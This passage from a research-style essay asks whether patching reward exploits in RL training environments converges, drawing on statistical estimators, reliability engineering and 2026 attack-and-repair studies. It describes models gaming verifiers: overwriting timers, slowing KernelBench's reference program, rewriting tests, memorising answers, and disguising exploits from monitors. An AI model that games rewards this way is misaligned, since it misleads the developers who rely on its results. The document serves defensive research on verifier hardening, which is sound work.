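| Failed attacks | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zhong and colleagues' automated repair system stops working on a task after three failed attacks in a row. Three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. If attacks on a task succeed half the time, three in a row will still fail one time in eight, and if they succeed a fifth of the time, three in a row will fail slightly more than half the time. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 201 of 295 exploitable tasks had no successful attack in three attempts after repair, and the same caution applies to that result.

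The upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. For a best guess, *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives Laplace's rule. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after n attacks have all failed, the chance that the next one succeeds is 1/(n + 2). After three failures the chance is 20%, which is high for a task that developers have stopped repairing.

Bringing the limit below 1% takes 299 failed attacks. Doing this for each of the 1,968 terminal tasks in the earlier audit would take about 590,000. A developer who cares only about the average success rate across the collection can instead attack 299 randomly chosen tasks once each. If all of those attacks fail, the average is probably below 1%, but every attack could still succeed on as many as 19 tasks.

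The limit also applies only to the kind of attacker tested. In one KernelBench task, the verifier divides a reference program's running time by the submission's, so an attacker can inflate the score by slowing the reference down. None of 49 attacks by a model that could not see the verifier's code used this exploit, so the limit for such attacks is 5.9%. Attackers that could read the code used it successfully twice, once with a reported speed-up of 93,862 times.

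### Exploits that appear only once

When some attacks succeed, the record contains more information. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out how to use it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. Their estimate of the chance that the next find will be of a new kind is

f₁/n,

where n is the number of finds and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once.

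This works because the next find should be new about as often as a find picked at random from the record would be new to someone who had seen only the others. The picked find would be new to that person if its kind appears nowhere else in the record, which is true of f₁ of the n finds.

Suppose a developer collects 200 successful attacks on an unpatched environment and sorts them by mechanism, and twelve mechanisms appear only once. The chance that the next successful attack uses an unknown mechanism is about 12/200, or 6%. If 40% of attacks succeed, about 2.4% of attempts succeed through an unknown mechanism. Patching every known mechanism would therefore remove most of the harm, provided the attacker did not switch to unknown ones. The estimate does not show how many unknown mechanisms there are, because the 6% could be spread over a dozen or thousands.

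Böhme applied this method to fuzzing by treating test inputs as animals in an ecological survey and the paths they take through a program as species. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, an image library that many browsers use. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, which gave an estimate of one new path about every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, the estimate was one every 1.3 million. Developers might instead watch the time since the last discovery, but this fell from 18 minutes at the first check to 31 seconds at the second, even though new paths were expected less often.

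No input crashed the program. An input that did would count as a new species, so Böhme uses the Good–Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that the next input causes a crash. At 12 hours, this bound was one in 142,000. But the simpler limit of 3/n, which also assumes that inputs are independent draws from an unchanging source, is one in 21 million, about 150 times lower. Good–Turing therefore adds little to the bound on crashes here, and is more useful as a sign of how much of the program's behaviour the fuzzer has yet to see.

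Böhme also estimates the total number of species with a formula by the statistician Anne Chao. If f₂ kinds have appeared exactly twice, at least about

f₁²/(2f₂)

kinds remain unseen. In the example with 200 attacks, suppose the developer knows 40 mechanisms, of which 12 have appeared once and 6 twice. The formula gives 144/12 = 12 unseen mechanisms, for a total of at least 52. It gives only a minimum because extremely rare mechanisms may leave no trace in the sample.

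Even this minimum is uncertain. Böhme's figures for libjpeg-turbo imply an estimated total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, so the 24-hour estimate was too low. The estimate by then was 5,408, so the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

### Comparing two searchers

Having two models search the same version of Firefox, as the previous section suggested, would be a form of capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals. They mark the animals in one catch, release them, and see how many appear in a second. If one searcher finds n₁ exploits, another finds n₂, and m are the same, the second has found a share m/n₁ of the first's exploits. Assuming that it found the same share of all exploits, the total is

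N = n₁n₂/m.

The assumption fails when both searchers find the same exploits easy. Take an environment with 100 exploits. Each searcher has a 90% chance of finding each of 40 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of 60 hard ones. On average:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits present | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Found by each searcher | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Found by both | 32.4 | 0.6 | 33 |
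| Found by at least one | 39.6 | 11.4 | 51 |

The estimated total is 42 × 42/33, or about 53. The searchers have already found 51 between them, so only two or three exploits seem to remain, when 49 actually do.

The two searchers in this example share no information, but their finds overlap because some exploits are harder than others for both. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in systems that run several versions of a program, each written by a separate team, so that a mistake in one version can be corrected by the others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, and the other versions are more likely to fail on it too. In experiments, these systems were more reliable than single versions, but much less reliable than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

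Zhong and colleagues likewise expect AI models of the same generation to find similar exploits, which helps a developer who wants to know what a similar model would exploit.

Using very different searchers can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose the second searcher had a 10% chance of finding each of the 40 exploits that were easy for the first and a 90% chance of finding each of the other 60. On average, the first searcher would find 42 exploits and the second 58, with only nine found by both. The estimated total would be 42 × 58/9, or about 271, when there are only 100.

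### Demonstrating very high reliability

Engineers of safety-critical systems have had to ask how much reliability failure-free testing can demonstrate. A frequently quoted requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

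They considered what an engineer with no other information should conclude from t₀ hours of testing without a failure. Under their model of complete prior ignorance, the probability of running for another t hours without failing is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running that long again before it fails. To justify an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, engineers would have to test for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Prior knowledge helps only if it is already very strong. An engineer would have to believe almost from the start that the program was reliable enough to have an even chance of lasting a million hours for 1,000 hours of testing to support that conclusion.

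Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Observing a single failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would give only a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

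Reliability growth models did not solve the problem of long test times. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of repair. According to the model, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing takes less time for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day in use and ten tests a second, the expected test length falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years.

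Developers of training environments seldom need such reliability. To show that attacks succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts, they need about 3,000 failed attacks in a row, which may be practical for an important environment. But no number of failed attacks can show that the success rate is zero, so testing alone cannot establish that no exploits remain.

Repairs add to the testing needed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair could make a program much less reliable, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is another long run without failures. Testing ten patches to an environment with 3,000 attacks each would take 30,000 attacks. A developer could reasonably test less after a small patch, but would then be relying partly on having read the patch.

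### When the searcher adapts

These estimates assume that the searcher stays the same, that its attempts are independent, and that people agree on which finds are distinct. A searcher that learns can undermine all three assumptions.

Many fuzzers learn from feedback by keeping inputs that reach new code and varying them, which raises the chance of finding whatever lies nearby. In Böhme's example, discoveries seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths shortly before the sixth hour, but the fuzzer then reached new code and eventually found more than 5,000. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimates substantially understate the risk when a fuzzer learns this way.

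The error should shrink with time for this type of fuzzer, because the fuzzer adapts only when it discovers something and discoveries become rarer. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) proposes experiments to test whether estimates become reliable once the number of code elements seen once falls to the number seen twice. A model in training may never settle, since it can keep changing even when it finds no new exploits. After 3,000 attempts without an exploit, the upper limit on its rate of exploitation is 0.1%, but that limit applies only to the model as it was during those attempts. If the next few hundred attempts include one rewarded exploit, training may make that exploit common.

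Attempts may not be independent even when the model stays fixed. Suppose a developer runs 300 attacks from ten prompts, and all 30 attacks from each prompt follow the same plan. The developer has in effect made ten attempts, so the upper limit on the success rate is 26% instead of 1%. A searcher that reads its earlier failures, as in Zhong and colleagues' system, avoids such repetition and may cover more ground. But its chance of success changes from one attempt to the next, so the formula, which assumes a constant rate, does not apply.

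Patching during the search causes a different problem. Good–Turing estimates depend on seeing some mechanisms repeatedly. If developers patch each mechanism perfectly when it first appears, every mechanism in the record appears once, and the estimated chance that the next successful attack uses a new mechanism is always 100%. This is true but useless, because the old mechanisms no longer work. For this reason, Böhme excludes searches in which a find cannot recur. Developers therefore need to collect the finds on a copy that they leave unpatched.

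Deciding whether two finds are distinct is difficult, even when classifying animals. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomists were right only 60% of the time when judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. In the example with 200 attacks, a reviewer who counted every rewording of a false program as a new mechanism might find 40 mechanisms that appeared once instead of 12, raising the estimate from 6% to 20%. A searcher that varies its wording to get past checks would produce many such rewordings. A searcher that learned to make exploits look like honest work would lower the estimate, because the reviewer would not count them.

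An attack that combines several new tricks can also distort the count. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) describe a program in which one run reaches about 1,000 linked pieces of code for the first time. Counting each piece separately gives a "probability" of discovery above 10. They instead count the runs that contain anything seen only once, which gives 3%. In tests on real programs, this reduced the median error by four fifths. A developer could count attacks that contain a new trick rather than the tricks themselves.

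Developers can restore much of what the estimates need by saving a copy of the model from one point in training, running separate attempts from varied prompts in an unpatched environment, and deciding beforehand how to count mechanisms. The result would apply only to that copy, just as Böhme's estimates for fuzzing cover only the inputs that the fuzzer used can generate.

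## Reward exploits compared with software faults

A developer who applies a growth model to an environment has to match each of the model's terms with something in training:

| Growth model | Patched environment |
|---|---|
| Fault | Weakness in the environment or verifier |
| Failure | Attempt that earns reward by using the weakness |
| Testing time | Number of attempts |
| Tester | Model in training |
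| Repair | Patch |

### How well the terms match

Like a software fault, a weakness can lie in the code unnoticed until something triggers it. KernelBench's verifier relied on an ordinary Python timing function, which did no harm until a submitted program overwrote it.

Failures and rewarded exploits have less in common. Users tend to report a crash, and a tester who has found one has no reason to keep causing it. But a rewarded exploit looks like a success in the training record, and training makes the model repeat it.

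The number of attempts is a reasonable measure of testing time, but it can overstate how thoroughly a single task has been tested. The training run described in *MiMo-V2.6* makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per step, or about 25,000 in all. Suppose a model uses a certain weakness once in 10,000 attempts. If the weakness is in software that every task shares, the model will use it two or three times per step. If it is in a single task, that task has to come up 625 times on average, with 16 attempts each time, before the model uses the weakness once. Exploits of terminal tasks mostly target the individual task, so those weaknesses receive far less testing than the total number of attempts suggests.

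The tester, here an AI model, also changes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked AI models to write incorrect patches that would still pass the tests of 49 real programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. Reinforcement learning may also make models exploit tests more often. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares the sibling models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on identical tasks and reports substantially more exploits by R1-Zero, the one trained by reinforcement learning.

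Patches for reward exploits are harder to check than ordinary software repairs. An engineer who repairs a program can rerun its tests, but a developer who repairs the tests has to check them against something else, such as a reference solution. Rajan did this with tests that a language model had written to block known exploits, and 62% of the tests rejected the reference solution.

### What counts as one exploit

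If every distinct attempt counts as a separate exploit, then changing a comment in the script that imitates xrandr would create a new one. The number of exploits is then finite but extremely large. MiMo-V2.6 can handle up to a million tokens, or word fragments, at a time. If a model had 100,000 tokens to choose from at each position, it could produce 10^5,000,000 different outputs of that length. With N that large, Bishop and Bloomfield's bound, N/(et), is too high to be useful.

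Counting mechanisms gives manageable numbers, but the totals depend on how people group the exploits. While hardening KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues' system made 171 changes to a shared store of defences. The final verifier for the task they examined retained code from 15 of those changes, which they describe as six layers of defence. A developer could reasonably report 171, 15 or six patches. A plot of the same discoveries might level off under the coarsest count and keep rising under the finest.

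Another approach counts the patches needed. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* trains models in simulated rule systems and measures a loophole by the smallest number of independent rule changes that would close it. In a simulation of airline ticketing, the model earned reward for cheap travel. It proposed booking a flight that connects at the traveller's real destination and skipping the last leg. It also suggested taking only hand luggage, comparing fuel surcharges and keeping the booking off frequent-flyer accounts. This one plan matched nine of the ten known amendments to the airline's rules.

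Closing an exploit with nine parts may take fewer than nine patches. If the plan works only when all its parts work, blocking any one of them is enough. But if the parts are alternative ways to save money, the airline has to block each one. It is therefore more useful to count the independent ways to get unearned reward that remain.

A structural fix can remove an unlimited number of exploits at once. In the KernelBench attack that slowed down the reference program, the submitted program used a Python function that lists the objects in memory, found the reference model among them, and made it do pointless calculations before each timed run. The attack was possible because both programs ran in the same process. Running them in separate processes prevents any submitted code from accessing the reference model. Growth models cannot represent such a fix, because they assume that each repair removes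 one fault.

The class may still be narrower than a developer hopes. Separate processes do not stop a program from returning an object that postpones the real calculation, so the final verifier needed another defence against this. One form of isolation also broke some legitimate programs, and Zhong and colleagues had to relax it.

### Bugs and badly stated goals

Engineers recognise a software fault by comparing what the program does with what it should do. This works for many environment weaknesses. Nobody intended a submission to replace the timer, so a developer who sees it happen knows what behaviour to restore. But when the household robot hides clutter under tables, the verifier is working as written. The developer must first work out what "clean" should mean, including in situations nobody has considered.

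Even detailed coding tasks can leave this unclear. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests, taken from the training data of an open coding agent, and ran them alongside reference fixes. For 169 of them, the results differed on a case that the task description covered. An AI reviewer judged 60 of these patches wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second AI reviewer agreed on 56 of the 60 but judged another 32 wrong. Fifteen of the patches judged harmless followed the task description more closely than the reference fix did.

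If the goal is uncertain, so is the number of exploits. Two developers could agree on everything a model did but disagree about which attempts were exploits. Patching would then involve deciding what the task is, which reliability growth models don't account for.

### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, studied when optimising a proxy, a reward that stands in for the true one, could ever make behaviour worse. They describe behaviour by a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) the average under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

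J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π′ to π would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that when all policies are available, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same value.

Allowing random behaviour can make an unhackable proxy hackable. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under the true reward, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, the proxy is unhackable, because no change of rooms raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. But if the robot can act at random, it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true reward.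 Switching to cleaning only the bedroom earns 1 under both, which raises the proxy while lowering the true reward.

The proof is short if a policy can toss a coin at the start and stick with the result. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Let π_λ be the mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ. Any policy π earns the same true reward as some mixture π_α and the same proxy reward as some mixture π_β. If α were smaller than β, a mixture with λ halfway between them would earn more true reward than π but less proxy reward, which would make the pair hackable. By the same argument, α cannot be larger. Therefore α always equals β, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

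Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose actions afresh in each situation, without an initial coin toss. They assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The result holds for any set of policies that contains some policy and every sufficiently small variation on it. The problem remains even when considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

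In any finite set of policies where at least two behave differently, every true reward has some proxy that is unhackable, is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. Skalse and colleagues leave open when such a proxy exists for infinite sets that do not contain all the small variations on any policy. They give one example in which such a proxy exists and another in which none does.

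A language model probably belongs in that open case if its parameters can vary continuously. Even a trillion parameters are too few to set the probabilities separately after every possible text, so the model cannot represent most small variations on its policy. Computers store parameters with limited precision, however, which makes the set of policies finite and guarantees that an unhackable proxy exists. This guarantee is little help in practice, because the proxy in the proof is constructed by gradually altering the true reward until two policies tie, and a developer would need to know the true reward already to do that.

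The theorem therefore does not show that patching must go on forever. Skalse and colleagues also acknowledge that its definition is very strict, because it counts disagreements between the true and proxy rewards that training would never encounter. In their example, an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes would earn a high true reward and a low proxy reward. A proxy that is hackable under this definition may never lead to hacking in practice.

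Later work uses a weaker standard. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy. It counts the proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repair method can rule out hacking in this sense. This guarantee resembles convergence in the sense of limited harm, since the model may still use exploits as long as it earns at least as much true reward overall as the base policy.

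### A weakness that no patch to the verifier removes

The file-destruction task has a more basic problem, because its verifier cannot distinguish overwriting from ordinary deletion and so must give both the same reward. Accepting both leaves the exploit in place, while rejecting both makes the task impossible.

Most weak tests are easier to repair. One incorrect patch in Rajan's audit special-cased the exact path that the test checked. Another recognised the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a prepared table. A test with different inputs would expose both. In the file task, there is no further test for the developer to write, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different evaluation infrastructure. Giving the verifier access to the disk beneath the container might be enough.

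### Rare exploits can become common

Faults in Adams's rarest class could safely wait because they stayed rare. Exploits may not. Suppose that an exploit works on every task in a training run, that no honest attempt succeeds, and that once the model has found the exploit, each training step doubles the odds of using it. With 25,000 attempts per step, the exploit would spread like this:

| Rate before training | Average steps until first use | Further steps until half of attempts use it |
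|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | less than 1 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | less than 1 | 13 |
| 1 in 1 million | 40 | 20 |
| 1 in 100 million | 4,000 | 27 |

An exploit that starts out a hundred times rarer takes only about seven more steps to spread once it has appeared. But the wait before its first use grows in proportion to its rarity, so an exploit with a rate of one in 100 million has only about a 7% chance of appearing during a 300-step run. Rarity therefore protects a run mainly by making an exploit less likely to appear.

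Experiments show increases of this size. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and two files, one with the problem and one with the test. The models could solve the puzzle, change its numbers or rewrite the test. Khalifa and colleagues first trained some models on about 15,600 sample solutions, of which 1.2% cheated. These models hardly ever cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but two of them reached peak cheating rates of 80% to 90% during training.

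A developer cannot reliably predict from an exploit's initial rate how quickly it will spread during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on coding tasks with deliberate weaknesses, and records when exploits first appeared in at least half of the attempts. Some models that started with a higher rate took longer to reach that point, and repeated runs with the same settings also differed. In one environment, models could earn reward by passing only the visible example tests. Among the attempts that did so, ordinary incorrect programs were fairly common at first and programs with memorised answers were much rarer, but memorised answers eventually became dominant.

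This is partly because training reinforces rewarded attempts, and exploits can be heavily overrepresented among them. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run in which the model copied leaked solutions in 12% of its attempts at one set of coding tasks. Those copied attempts made up 43% of the attempts that earned reward.

### Common exploits can hide others

Once a model relies on one exploit, training does little to push it toward others. Khalifa and colleagues examined two of the models that learned to cheat. When each gave its most probable answer, one cheated on 96% of puzzles, always by changing the test file, and the other cheated on 61%, always by changing the target number in the problem file. The environment had both weaknesses throughout, but a developer who watched only one of these models would have discovered only one weakness.

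Suppose a model uses its most common exploit in 96% of attempts and a second exploit in one of every 1,000 remaining attempts. The second exploit would appear once in 25,000 attempts overall. If the developer patched the first and the model otherwise behaved as before, the second would appear once in 1,000. The rate of new discoveries would rise after a successful repair, whereas reliability growth models predict a fall.

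Khalifa and colleagues did not patch the first exploit and then continue training, so their experiment does not show how soon a second would have appeared. But Zhong and colleagues designed their repair system around the way blocking one exploit forces the attacker to reveal others. A developer should expect some new exploits to appear after each important patch, and the patch did not necessarily create them.

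### Exploits that nobody notices

The premise that developers notice every exploit fails most clearly when an exploit looks like ordinary success. The incorrect patches in Rajan's audit were in the agent's training data because they had passed their tests, and each had trained the agent to treat an incorrect solution as correct. The first AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 patches incorrect.

Patching removes the exploits that developers can recognise, so a growing share of those left are ones they cannot recognise. If an environment had 100 exploits and the developer's checks could recognise only 80, patching would eventually remove those 80. Reports of new exploits would then stop, but the other 20 would still earn reward and could become more common.

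Developers can add a monitor that withholds reward from suspected exploits, but as Deng and colleagues note, this may teach the model to disguise them. *MiMo-V2.6* describes training in which attempts that a grader confirmed as exploits received no reward. These stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training, but with 25,000 attempts per step, 2% would still be 500. The figure also excludes exploits the grader missed, which training would reinforce.

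### The nearest unblocked strategy

According to a well-known argument in AI safety, patches will mostly redirect a model to similar exploits. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the example of an imaginary AI that has the goal of human happiness and plans to give people heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for that, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. When they ban the known drugs, it starts to design a new one. When they ban it from giving people drugs at all, it plans to pay humans to do it. Each penalty removes the best remaining option, and the next best is usually very similar.

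Arbital lists three conditions for an AI to replace a blocked action with a similar one. The AI must search for whatever achieves its goal. There must be too many similar actions for the programmers to list. The programmers must also have no exact definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer can check every square. Chess fails the third, because its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning.

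Environments vary in the same way. Sorting a given list is more like chess, because a verifier can check the result completely, as long as the program being tested cannot tamper with the verifier. Writing a useful report is closer to the happiness example.

Developers who patch reward exploits one at a time are already building something like a system that maximises an objective by any method not on a forbidden list. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that reasonable people would not build such a system because the design is obviously hopeless. That may or may not be true of future AI.

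Some evidence suggests that models behave as the argument predicts. When *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* extended training to 100 rounds in five of its simulated rule systems, later strategies in the drug-patent and credit-card systems kept the same underlying exploit and adjusted to the wording of the patches. In a separate experiment, raising the penalties in the scoring rules by up to 20 times delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model found. However, the training gave extra reward for beating the best score so far, which pushed the model to keep searching. In ordinary tasks, the reward usually stops rising once the model has solved the task.

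A better designed patch might also block neighbouring exploits. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could learn from enough examples of patches to infer the other patches people would want. The post does not settle this, and it notes that the AI might learn to manipulate the people instead.

### When honest work is the easiest route

The argument leaves out the possibility that the nearest unblocked strategy is to do the task. Rajan found this even with a model that was trying to cheat. When the model had not seen the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" were that fix. If the correct repair is only a line or two, inventing an incorrect one that passes the tests can take more work than writing the correct one.

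Models in training also often solve tasks honestly when they could cheat. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models without first showing them examples of cheating. Six got better at solving the puzzles and did not learn to cheat, although they could have exploited both weaknesses. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested two models on coding tasks with contradictory tests, which can be passed only by cheating. The models cheated 52% and 13% of the time after training on deliberately exploitable tasks, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after ordinary coding training.

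A simple calculation shows why honest success matters so much. Suppose an exploit and an honest solution earn the same reward, and training multiplies the odds of each relative to failure by the same factor. If the model initially uses the exploit in a share e of attempts and succeeds honestly in a share h, the exploit's eventual share is

e/(e + h).

With e at one in a million and h at 10%, the exploit ends up in about one attempt in 100,000. If h is zero, it ends up in every attempt. Leaving a rare exploit unpatched is therefore much less risky on tasks the model can already solve some of the time.

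This protection fails when an exploit earns more reward than an honest solution, as slowing down KernelBench's reference program did. It may also fail when exploits spread between tasks. In Deng and colleagues' simulator, reinforcing an exploit on one task can make it more likely on others, including some that the model could have solved honestly.

Task order also affects when exploits take over. When Deng and colleagues put easy tasks first, exploits took over earlier than under many other orders, possibly because the hard tasks came together at the end, where few honest attempts succeeded. They then used the simulator to choose four better orders. In real training runs with these orders, exploits took over 97% later on average than under four standard orders, even though nobody had patched any weaknesses.

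## Discovery and attack rates in repeatedly patched environments

In 2026, several research groups repeatedly patched environments. Some recorded how often attacks succeeded, and others counted the new exploits that a searcher found. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether patching converges, although most ran for 15 iterations or fewer.

### The attack-and-repair loop

Zhong and colleagues automated patching with a loop of three AI agents:

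1. An attacker looks for an exploit. It gets up to three attempts per iteration and can read summaries of its earlier failures.
2. A fixer studies the successful attack and edits the verifier to block it. If the attacker turns out to have solved the task honestly, the fixer can leave the verifier alone.
3. A solver attempts the patched task honestly. The loop keeps the patch if the solver passes. Otherwise it discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

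The next iteration attacks the patched verifier. The loop stops after three failed attacks in a row, which are weak evidence of security, or after a set number of iterations.

Zhong and colleagues gave the attacker an advantage by letting it read the verifier's code, which a model in training normally cannot do. They also let fixers working on different tasks share patches to common scoring software. The attacker and fixer were both Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model. Zhong and colleagues tested the results with stronger models that had taken no part in the loop and could not read the verifier's code.

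### Known attacks and new exploits on KernelBench

The loop ran on 100 KernelBench tasks, which all use the same verifier, and Zhong and colleagues tested the version of the verifier it produced for one task. They prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro with 15 published exploit strategies, which produced 133 attacks. They also collected 49 attacks from each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 without giving the models any hints. The table shows how many attacks succeeded after the researchers relaxed some checks that had blocked honest solutions.

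| Iteration | Published strategies | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | Claude Opus 4.7, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 62% | 76% | 61% |
| 2 | 17% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 61% | 2% |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the test attacks had stopped working by iteration 8, but the loop's own attacker was still finding new exploits when the loop ended after 14 iterations. This attacker could read the code, so it found exploits that the test attackers missed. Patching had therefore converged in the sense that the test attacks failed, but not in the sense that no new exploits could be found.

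The zero success rates are also less certain than they look. If the 133 attacks based on published strategies were independent, the 95% upper limit on their success rate would be 2.2%. But they used only 15 strategies, and the limit for 15 independent attacks would be 18%.

Zhong and colleagues generated the test attacks once and scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. The comparison is clean because only the verifier changes, and it fairly represents attackers that never learn whether they succeeded. The experiment did not test a model in training, which learns this through the reward and can change its approach after a patch.

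A repair loop can stop finding exploits because its attacker is weak, even though a stronger attacker would still succeed. This happened in a second version of the loop, where the attacker could not read the verifier's code and the fixers did not share patches. The loop stopped at iteration 2, when the attacker could find no more exploits. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints still succeeded 20% of the time, down from 76%, and Claude Opus 4.7's succeeded 61% of the time, the same as before any repair.

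### Repairs that block honest solutions

Successful attacks jumped at iteration 5 because Zhong and colleagues corrected a verifier that had become too strict. The version produced by the loop blocked all of Gemini's attacks without hints and 95% of those based on published strategies, but it also rejected every honest solution. After the researchers relaxed two of its checks, 98% of Gemini's honest solutions passed again, but so did 61% of its attacks without hints. Much of the verifier's apparent security had come from rejecting almost everything. By iteration 8 the loop had added better defences, and relaxing the same checks let no test attacks through.

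The loop did not detect the problem because Zhong and colleagues had replaced the AI solver with a fixed reference solution to save time. That solution never used the standard function for compiling custom graphics code, so it kept passing after a patch broke that function. At iteration 11 the fixer detected the damage and narrowed the patch, and 94% of Gemini's honest solutions passed. The loop then copied the broader patch back from other tasks, and by iteration 13 none passed.

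Patches can also block honest solutions from some solvers more than others. At iteration 11, 94% of Gemini's honest solutions passed but only 22% of Claude Opus 4.7's did, because another patch had broken a way of managing the graphics processor that Opus tended to use and Gemini rarely did.

An AI solver reduces these losses but does not prevent them. Zhong and colleagues used one on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a text terminal. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks without hints fell from 39% to 17%, but the share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. This caught agents that faked a finished result, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different and equally reasonable method.

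Zeng and colleagues tested a patching loop with and without three checks: an AI reviewer that rejects patches which change the task, a replay of known honest solutions, and a fresh attempt by a solver. After 15 iterations, 91% of honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 passed with the checks, compared with 71% without them. The verifiers patched without the checks were slightly harder to attack, so a developer who measured only attacks would have preferred them.

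The fresh attempt caught errors that replaying old solutions missed. In one task, all 11 stored solutions passed after a patch, but a new solution failed because it needed a file that the verifier no longer received. The fixer restored the file and kept the rest of the patch.

Asking an AI judge whether a repair works is a poor substitute for testing the repair. In one of Rajan's experiments, a judge concluded that newly written tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable programming tasks. When Rajan ran the tests against the exploits and the reference solutions, only one of the seven repairs worked.

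Honest solutions can also fail for reasons unrelated to exploits. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software* and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, although the benchmark's developers had reviewed and attacked the tasks before release. The instructions did not match the verifier in 57% of the defective tasks. In 43%, something outside the task had changed, such as a software package or a website, so an environment can gain defects even if nobody edits it.

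### Fifteen iterations on Terminal Bench

Zeng and colleagues followed 102 Terminal Bench tasks through 15 iterations. They started with a structural fix that moved each verifier into a separate sandbox. The verifier receives only specified files from the agent's workspace, so the agent cannot edit the verifier or replace the programs it relies on. The loop then repaired the remaining weaknesses, using a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as both attacker and fixer.

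At several stages, Claude Opus 5 attacked every task three times without access to the verifier's code and three times with it. It also made three honest attempts.

| Stage | Successful attacks, without code access | Successful attacks, with code access | Honest attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Isolated verifier | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Iteration 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
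| Iteration 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| Iteration 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Iteration 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

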